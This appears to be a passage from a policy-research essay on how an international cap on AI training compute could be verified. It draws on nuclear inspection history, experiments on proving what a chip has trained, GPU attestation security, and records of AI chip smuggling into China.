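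The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency began by inspecting research reactors, expanded to all declared facilities during the 1960s, and started looking for undeclared ones in the 1990s. The superpowers allowed inspectors to count intermediate-range missiles before allowing them to count long-range ones, where more was at stake.

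From this history Baker derived two preparations:

- **Inspection methods that protect secrets:** Researchers must develop ways to check what chips have done that are private, secure and affordable.
- **A limited first system that can grow:** Governments should start with incomplete verification, but give it flexible legal powers and methods that work on a larger scale, so that they can close its gaps quickly when the political will appears.

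With both preparations in place, he argued, the main foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states had already managed with nuclear weapons. He called this "qualified optimism" and said the preparations would be difficult.

Baker's conclusion is reasonable as he stated it, but it depends heavily on the first preparation, which includes the proof of training transcript. Shavit could define such a proof but not supply one, and the history of missiles and uranium cannot show whether anyone will find one. A treaty drafter who quotes Baker's conclusion without the words "with certain preparations" would be presenting unfinished research as an established result.

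His test of what is manageable also considers each difficulty separately. The Agency's safeguards had to cope with all three together, which supports his view, but Daley argues that in AI the difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

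In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would need inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections, but the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

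### Nuclear methods applied to chip accounts

Baker's most detailed contribution to AI verification is an appendix on how inspectors could account for AI chips as they do for nuclear material. He imagined a treaty under which states would ensure that every advanced AI chip has the required security features and a unique identifier. They would also report the locations of their chips and chip-making machines. Chips of data-centre quality would have to stay in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping plants, except when being moved between them.

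He then went through the ways a state might cheat and matched each one with methods from nuclear verification:

| What the state might do | What Baker adapted to catch it |
|---|---|
| Make more chips than it reports at a declared factory | Meters on the machines, checks on the materials the factory buys, and monitors at its gates |
| Build a secret factory | Satellites, records of equipment sales, and short-notice inspections of suspect sites |
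| Take chips out of a declared data centre | Random checks of identifiers, and video cameras |
| Hide chips in another room of the same building | Comparison of the building with its declared floor plan, and inspectors at the exits |
| Run a secret data centre | Satellites, records of equipment purchases, and short-notice inspections |
| Pretend to scrap chips and keep them | Inspectors who watch the destruction, or storage until the chips are obsolete |
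| Tamper with the chips' security features | Examination of a random sample, and video cameras |

The idea of gate monitors comes from the missile treaties. Teams of 30 foreign inspectors lived near three missile assembly plants and checked every departing vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to do far more searching.

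Baker counted at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two would catch a state trying to get chips to a secret location, and at least two more would detect chips already there. The fifth is human sources, such as whistleblowers, spies and employees whom inspectors have a right to interview. He counted three layers against tampering: examination of the chips, video surveillance and, again, human sources.

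If five layers each independently missed half of all violations, about 3% would escape all five. Baker did not put a figure on every layer, though he thought some combinations of methods could reach 90% on their own. In practice, the layers would not be independent. For example, satellites and purchase records are both weak at detecting a small secret site in a country full of ordinary data centres. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence also removes a layer from both counts.

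The accounts also have to be accurate from the start. Baker reasoned that a chip at an undeclared location must either have come from secret production or have left a declared site, but this holds only for chips made after the accounts begin, and millions of AI chips are already in use. Inspectors discovered that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted in its first declaration to the Agency. A false first declaration of chips would be harder to expose, because computing doesn't leave chemical evidence as nuclear processing does. Baker called his scheme an illustration of what would be possible, rather than a policy he recommended.

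### Objections to the analogy

He listed the lack of such evidence among the main differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Inspectors who wiped surfaces at three suspected sites in Iran found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. A warehouse that once held a thousand H100s would contain no comparable traces after the owner moved the chips out.

A second difference, more serious for a compute cap, is that inspectors may have to find out how somebody has used a computer. Baker found no obvious precedent for this in nuclear arms control. A missile in the wrong place breaks a treaty whatever its owner intends, but a chip in a declared data centre may be training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. The nuclear record therefore supports his chip accounting much better than it supports checks on what the chips have trained.

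Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons. They began serious nuclear negotiations after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and Baker expected them to tolerate less intrusion for AI until its risks became more pressing. The concentrated chip supply chain described earlier is one difference that favours AI.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including Baker's, and collected the objections of the analogy's critics. Some of them have fairly good answers:

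- **AI is digital and hard to detect (Stewart):** The reply that Sastry and colleagues gave to Kissinger and Allison applies here too, since inspectors would look for chips.
- **AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not (Kaushik; Klyman and Piliero):** Nuclear technology has peaceful uses as well, and safeguards exist to keep them separate from military ones. This answers only half of the objection, because a power station has one main product and a data centre has thousands.
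- **Private organisations lead AI development (Klyman and Piliero; Sepasspour; Stewart):** The Agency already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants.
- **AI changes quickly and unpredictably (Sepasspour):** Baker's second preparation is meant to deal with this, although the slow growth of safeguards suggests that it will be difficult.

Boudreaux and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that governments disagree about the risks of AI. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading. Daley makes the related point that a large enough lead in AI might be decisive and permanent. A government that expects to gain such a lead has little reason to accept limits, however good the verification. Daley therefore thinks people can learn from nuclear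 history how to think about inspection and secrecy, but sees no reason in it to expect the same willingness to compromise.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows which failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a good defence of studying the subject, but it does not support Baker's conclusion, which depends on the difficulties in the two fields being similar in size.

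*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the Agency's authority depends on measurement, and that nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities the way its inspectors count centrifuges and analyse isotopes. Fujimoto and Benz likewise find that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on. A compute cap avoids part of this problem by using the number of operations in a training run as a rough proxy for capability.

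### Evidence from other security agreements

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the International Atomic Energy Agency and the START treaties with agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of military technology. For each, they asked who could inspect what, who made the decisions, and what happened when a state broke the rules.

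The biological weapons treaty, which critics of the pause letter had cited, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme called Biopreparat, which employed over 50,000 people and ran until 1991. The treaty's other members learned of the programme only because two of its scientists defected, one to Britain in 1989 and the other to the United States in 1992. The case supports the conclusion of Wasil and colleagues that verification is essential to such agreements, though Iraq came close to a nuclear bomb under a treaty that did have inspectors.

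Governments later tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its ambassador argued that a state could still hide significant work in places it did not have to declare. American drug companies had also lobbied against inspections because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have the same fear and at least as much influence, so Baker's first preparation has to satisfy them as well as governments.

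The nature of the technology also made inspection harder, as Daley notes, citing research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they are as visible as industrial plants but as ambiguous as fermenters.

Chemical weapons inspectors have stronger powers on paper. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which may not refuse. Baker's later report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no such inspection has taken place. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. After investigators established this, the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security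 Council.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, has no inspections and decides everything by consensus. Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the list of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. If an AI agreement needed every member's consent to lower its compute cap, one member could block the change in the same way.

Baker mainly asked whether inspectors detected violations. Wasil and colleagues also looked at what happened afterwards, and their cases are less encouraging. Syria faced few consequences for a violation that investigators had proved. In terms of the earlier two-state example, the chance of detection was high, but the penalty was too small to deter the violation.

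### New START and Iran up to 2026

Verification under New START failed because inspections stopped, not because anyone deceived the inspectors. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could send inspectors to check the other's compliance.

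None of the three treaties behind Baker's strongest example of verification between great powers is still in force. START I ended first, and the United States later left the INF Treaty over a Russian missile. New START expired in February 2026, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

A compute cap between the United States and China would face the same danger. Baker's evidence is mostly about how well inspectors detected cheating while both sides were cooperating, and much less about how long cooperation lasts. A quarrel over Taiwan could end inspections of data centres, just as the war in Ukraine ended inspections of missile bases.

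Inspectors lost access in Iran because of war. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have not returned to the other main facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that same month, for the first time in 20 years. In November the Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

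The largest uncertainty concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level that weapons need. The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, which might be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Grossi said on 18 November 2026 that inspectors had been unable to track the stock for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

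International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have never seen one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit the next day, but that day's attacks prevented them. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews correctly adds that being unable to verify Iran's stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

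On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suggested that the Agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whether or not he believed this, Baker and Daley both describe the same fear of espionage, and bombing gives any government a stronger reason for it.

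These events do not strictly contradict Baker's finding about Additional Protocols, because Iran had stopped applying its Protocol before he published. But they show that a refusal may leave important facts unknown, even when it is reported. In theory the Agency can report a state merely because it cannot verify its compliance, and Shavit likewise wanted inspectors to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Iran has refused and the Agency has reported it, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is.

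Iran is also the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce limits by bombing. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the Agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. The strikes may therefore have stopped work at the known sites, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the material that had been there. Chips are easier to move than buildings, so a government that expected an airstrike on a data centre might remove them first.

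## Experiments on proving what a chip has trained

Unlike the nuclear record, experiments can show whether anyone could check a training run. Since 2021 computer scientists have tested several ways of checking a trainer's account of how it produced a model. They used far smaller models than a compute cap would restrict, and most of them were concerned with theft, fraud or unreliable research rather than treaties.

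### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit's idea of re-running short segments of training comes from proof of learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check that a hired contractor had done the training. The trainer saves copies of the weights and a signed record of the data used in each step. The checker reruns a segment from one saved copy and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next saved copy.

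Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts a number *y* by multiplying *w* by an input *x*. Each training step corrects the weight by a tenth of the error times the input:

new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (*y* − *wx*) × *x*

The trainer starts from *w* = 0, uses four examples, and saves the weight after every second one.

| Step | Example (*x*, *y*) | New weight | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.2 | |
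| 2 | (2, 2) | 0.52 | Yes |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 0.768 | |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.6608 | Yes |

The checker starts from 0.52, repeats steps 3 and 4, and gets perhaps 0.6609, because its hardware rounds a little differently. With a tolerance of 0.001, the segment passes. If the trainer had secretly used the example (1, 4) at step 3 while declaring (1, 3), its saved weight would be 0.7208. The rerun would then differ from the saved weight by 0.06, sixty times the tolerance.

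Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps on a standard set of 50,000 small images. They expressed each error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 after repeating a single step and about 0.95 after repeating the whole run. Even with the same starting weights and data order, the full rerun ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would, so a checker has to test short segments of the training.

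Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof of training would take at least as much work as honest training. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Zhang and co-authors and Fang and co-authors later showed that an attacker could produce false proofs with little work. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, working with Jia and others from the original team, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training arrives at its weights.

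### Using memorisation to test the training data

Shavit helped to write the first experimental follow-up to his own design. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test cheap enough to apply to every segment of a run. They found one in a habit of language models, which briefly memorise what they have just read. For a passage *d* and saved weights *W*, they calculated

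*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

If the transcript puts a passage between the seventh and eighth saved copies, *M* should jump at the eighth and then fade as training goes on. A faked copy won't show the jump. The checker only has to run the model on a sample of the data, without training anything. With a 1% sample, the new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, close to the 1% Shavit had wanted.

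They also made the trainer calculate its random starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order, so a forger cannot pick data to explain finished weights. Their definition closed the gap in Shavit's formula described earlier by requiring the checker to reject any feasible forgery with high probability.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Choi and colleagues also examined published copies of the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion weights. The memorisation signal was clearer in the larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

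| False transcript | Did the tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Yes. The weights jump at the join, and later copies show no memory of the earlier data |
| The same, with invented copies to smooth the join | Yes. The invented copies have not memorised the data assigned to them |
| Less data than the trainer claims | Yes, even with only 5% missing, though a rerun has to confirm it |
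| Undeclared data on top of the declared data | Not through memorisation, but a rerun of an affected segment exposes it |
| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | No |
| Tiny changes made directly to the weights | No |

Undeclared data is the most important case for a compute cap, because a state that trains past the cap has to hide the extra training. Suppose a checker re-runs 10 of a run's 100 segments at random. If 30 segments contain hidden training, the checker has a 98% chance of picking at least one of them, but if only 5 do, the chance falls to 42%. A state that used twice the declared data and packed the excess into 5 segments would do 21 times the declared training in each. The weights would probably move suspiciously far in those segments, although Choi and colleagues left open whether a false learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights)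 could disguise this. Their method is therefore better suited to a compute cap than to copyright disputes or the search for backdoors, where a few documents may matter.

The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer has to commit to the data before training on it. The experiments also assumed that the checker could see all the data and weights and could be trusted to keep them secret, which is the hardest part to arrange between rival states.

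*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds another safeguard. If inspectors have already accounted for nearly all of a state's computing time, the state has little left to forge a convincing transcript. This makes the transcript more trustworthy, but it requires a complete register of chips, which is difficult to compile for the reasons given earlier.

### Making a rerun exact

A forger could exploit the tolerance, but an inspector needs it only because chips round after every addition and different chips add long sums in different orders. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

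Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, eliminated the discrepancies between chips in tests on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds after each layer of the model. Two chips then disagree only when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, so the trainer records which way it rounded those values and the auditor does the same. They trained a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. In both cases the auditor got exactly the trainer's weights. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

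Exact agreement lets both sides compare short hashes instead of whole models. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs first diverged, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 78,000 steps. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, which is too expensive for a frontier model, but an inspector could use the same rounding records to check selected segments. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

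The company Gensyn is building a network for training models on many untrusted computers. Its paper *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that makes every chip do its sums in the same order. Verde has at least two servers do the same job and settles any dispute between them. This takes between two and ten times the original computation in total.

Gensyn then used the library to train a whole language model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, and say that anyone can repeat any step of its main training run bit for bit. They fixed the order of the data and the order of the sums, so the result does not depend on how many machines took part. An auditor can use one NVIDIA card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer to check a step that ran on a large cluster.

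Shavit had worried that his design might need a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip. Bit-for-bit agreement across manufacturers would make that unnecessary, and even the smallest mismatch would count as evidence. However, the developer has to use the special operations from the start and accept slower training, so a treaty would probably have to make them compulsory. Gensyn also published all the training data, whereas a state would want to keep its own secret. The newest work aims to extend exactness to less precise arithmetic. *CertiSum* (2026), for example, concerns training in MXFP4, a four-bit number format.

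In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present software meant to let researchers prove claims about their models without anyone repeating the training. It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random selection of updates. Liu and Sharma prove that a cheater must either disturb the fingerprint or change so many weights that a rerun is likely to reveal the change. In a run with 2.02 billion weights, split over several chips, training with the software took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

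This overhead is low enough for practical use. The weakness is that the program signing the fingerprints runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguised its code and assumed that the trainer could not forge its output. This may be good enough for a research paper, but I would not rely on it against a government that can put its best engineers on the problem for years. A signer inside the chip's firmware, where Shavit wanted to put his snapshots, would be harder to attack.

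### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would make the shared cluster unnecessary, but Shavit thought them far too slow for large models. Researchers have since made progress, but mostly on small networks or easier tasks.

Garg and co-authors published a proof of training in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one pass over about 262,000 examples took 72 seconds with this method, while their own method trained and audited the same model in 7 seconds. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handled neural networks with millions of weights. Accounts of its speed differ. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a network of 10 million weights, while Liu and Sharma give less than a second per update.

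A later system, Kaizen, proves the training of a 10-million-weight version of VGG-11, an image network. Srivastava and colleagues put the proving time at 22 minutes for one update on 16 images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at about 15 minutes. Even at the lower figure, proving a run with as many steps as Jia's would take more than two years.

Proving takes less computation if the training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each step took between 17 and 31 seconds to prove, and a laptop could check the proof in milliseconds. But a compute cap is meant to limit the enormous training run that comes before fine-tuning.

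Liang and colleagues handled much larger models by proving test results instead of the training itself, which they call "prohibitively expensive" to prove at this scale. The trainer commits to a finished set of weights, the auditor then chooses some test questions, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only the main operations. Such a proof might help a regulator learn what a secret model can do. But it contains no information about how much computation the training used, so it cannot show that anyone kept to a compute cap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still places proofs of training at the prototype stage.

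### The security of attestation

In Shavit's proposal, chips must also prove that they are running the approved firmware. NVIDIA already sells a version of this as part of "confidential computing", which lets customers use rented GPUs without exposing their data to the machine's owner. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that each GPU contains a secret key fixed in its hardware. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to obtain a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. The customer checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company.

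The signed report also leaves out information a treaty would need. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, it identifies the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That could confirm that a chip started with the logging firmware, but not how long the chip had been training a model or how many other chips were used.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100's confidential mode leaves its main memory and its fast connections to other GPUs unprotected, while the newer B100 generation encrypts both. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that an H100 in this mode also needs an Intel or AMD host processor with its own protections, so a flaw in that processor can undermine the whole system.

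Srivastava and colleagues warned that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. Researchers have come close to this by attacking the host processor. In October 2025, the academic study TEE.fail reported extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors and using them to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing as well. The attack required physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against. Cloud customers may accept that risk because they have some reason to trust the company that runs the data center, but under a treaty the data center's owner is the party suspected of cheating. The result supports Shavit's decision to combine secure firmware with physical inspections and counts against proposals to do without inspectors.

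### From these experiments to a frontier run

Training Choi's GPT-2 took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order, is 15 million times larger. The further training of GPT-2 in Srivastava's experiment took less than 10¹⁵ operations, which one H100 can do in about two seconds. The demonstrations of 2026 are closer to that scale, but training a model with 2 billion weights on a trillion tokens still takes about 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

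| Part of the 2023 design | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chip proves which firmware it started with | Works in commercial products, but not against every physical attack |
| Firmware saves weight snapshots at random moments | None of these experiments tested it. Liu and Sharma's software does something similar at 2 billion weights |
| A rerun reproduces the recorded weights | Works at small scale, up to about 2 billion weights |
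| A false transcript fails | Works against several known forgeries of a 124-million-weight model, with no general proof |
| The check covers reinforcement learning | Choi's method does not, and none of the other experiments demonstrated it |
| Rival states share a trusted cluster | None of these experiments tested it |

The difference in scale does not by itself rule out these methods, because the same calculations in the same order should give the same answer in a model of any size, and memorisation seems to grow stronger in larger models. But it does affect how powerful the trusted cluster would have to be. If a run of 10²⁶ operations consists of 100,000 updates, each update takes 10²¹ operations, which would occupy one H100 for 29 days at 40% efficiency. Gensyn's idea of volunteers checking one step each on ordinary computers would not work at that size.

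Even if inspectors re-ran only 1% of such a run, they would need about a thousand H100s for a month, and more for every other large model they checked that month. The shared cluster would then be a substantial data centre, and during each check it would hold the weights and training data that the two governments most want to keep from each other.

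## Observations of chip flows and training runs

Inspectors can re-run a training transcript only if they know which chips to ask about. The research of 2023 and 2024 therefore relied on four assumptions: governments could keep track of AI chips, dangerous models would need very large training runs, those runs would take place at a few big sites, and outsiders could see the sites. Nobody has yet tried to enforce a compute cap, but by December 2026 smugglers, AI companies and volunteers had produced evidence on all four.

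### How many chips went missing

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking, but *5G CATS* (2026) points out that they govern sales and do not verify where the chips end up.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

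Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000.

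The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter comes to light, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything between 10% and 80%. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the reported chips.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS, so their agreement provides little additional evidence that the estimates are right.

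Customs records are better independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

At 40% efficiency, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. They did not all go to one buyer, but a buyer could exceed a compute cap with far fewer. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* about an order for 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year.

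### Dummy servers and swapped labels

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its senior vice presidents and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China.

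Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during a visit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers were already gone. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, one of the men, Willy Sun, and his associates allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

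Shavit's inspectors would be harder to fool because they would read records stored in the chip, which a dummy server does not have. The case supports his view that the evidence must come from the chip itself. It also counts against any scheme that relies on an owner's inventory, as one option in the Chip Security Act might.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how slowly governments can act on suspicion. It had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, but NVIDIA could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials began investigating in 2024, and NVIDIA put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed still made large imports after that date, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Raj reports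 in *Explained* that the Commerce Department blacklisted the company only in November 2026.

The FBI's investigation of another Californian business led to an arrest on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Investigators in cases like this one reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS*, and a forbidden training run would be over by then.

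There was no chip registry, so none of this shows that one would fail. Buyers did not have to report each resale, and the chips did not transmit their location. Megaspeed's missing chips came to light through a comparison of what the company had bought with what it could show, which a registry would make routine. The total number of chips produced is also fairly easy to establish. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's output from its revenue and checks the result against the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025.

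Older chips without location checks remain the hardest to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommended that governments closely track resales of H100s throughout 2025 and suggested tax incentives for universities and start-ups with few chips to move them into large data centres.

The Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one to supply a data centre anywhere that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS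 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is low enough to matter for a compute cap.

The smuggling record weakens the assumption most clearly for a small state, which could buy a few thousand chips through front companies without fearing prosecution at home. A company runs a greater risk, since investigators often catch smugglers eventually. Smuggling matters little for a major power. China obtained roughly two-thirds of its computing power by legal import or domestic production, and the United States has no need to smuggle. A treaty between them would depend on whether each had declared its own chips honestly.

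### Capable models from smaller runs

A compute cap works only if the models people fear need more training compute than the models they accept. In early 2023, compute was a good guide to a model's capability. But Epoch AI later found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A cap set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger. OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with later models, so GPT-5 is an exception to the trend.

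Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but researchers disagree about how fast this happens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of prediction error had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition.

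Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned what the fast estimates mean. They tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and reviewed the literature on others. Together these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain, whereas the work of Ho and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to transformers, which helps large models much more than small ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, someone secretly training a small model has gained less from new algorithms than the headline rate suggests.

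Developers have also moved much of their computing from ordinary training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. This makes a cap harder to define. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model uses two operations per weight to generate a token and six to learn from one. If it makes five attempts at each problem and learns only from the best, it uses ten operations per weight to generate text for every six it uses to learn. A cap that counted only weight updates would miss more than 60% of the computing.

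The share can be higher in practice. The company Prime Intellect used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model in its reinforcement learning run INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If negotiators defined training compute to include generating attempts, inspectors would have to distinguish those attempts from answers to customers, though the chips perform the same operations for both. Sastry and colleagues hoped to recognise training by its network traffic, but a cluster that generates attempts would look different from the training clusters they had in mind.

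A cap on training also does not limit inference, the use of a finished model. An owner can let a legal model reason for longer, as Hooker had already pointed out, and can also run thousands of copies of it on a hard problem. Major powers and the largest companies benefit most from this gap because they own the most chips. A small state with a few thousand chips gains more from improvements in training efficiency, especially if researchers elsewhere publish the methods.

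### Training over slow connections

In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every update. This works inside one building, but home internet connections are far too slow for it. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Developers reduce the traffic by communicating less often and sending less each time. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for up to 500 updates. The sites then pool their changes and continue from the result. The final model is slightly worse than one trained in the usual way.

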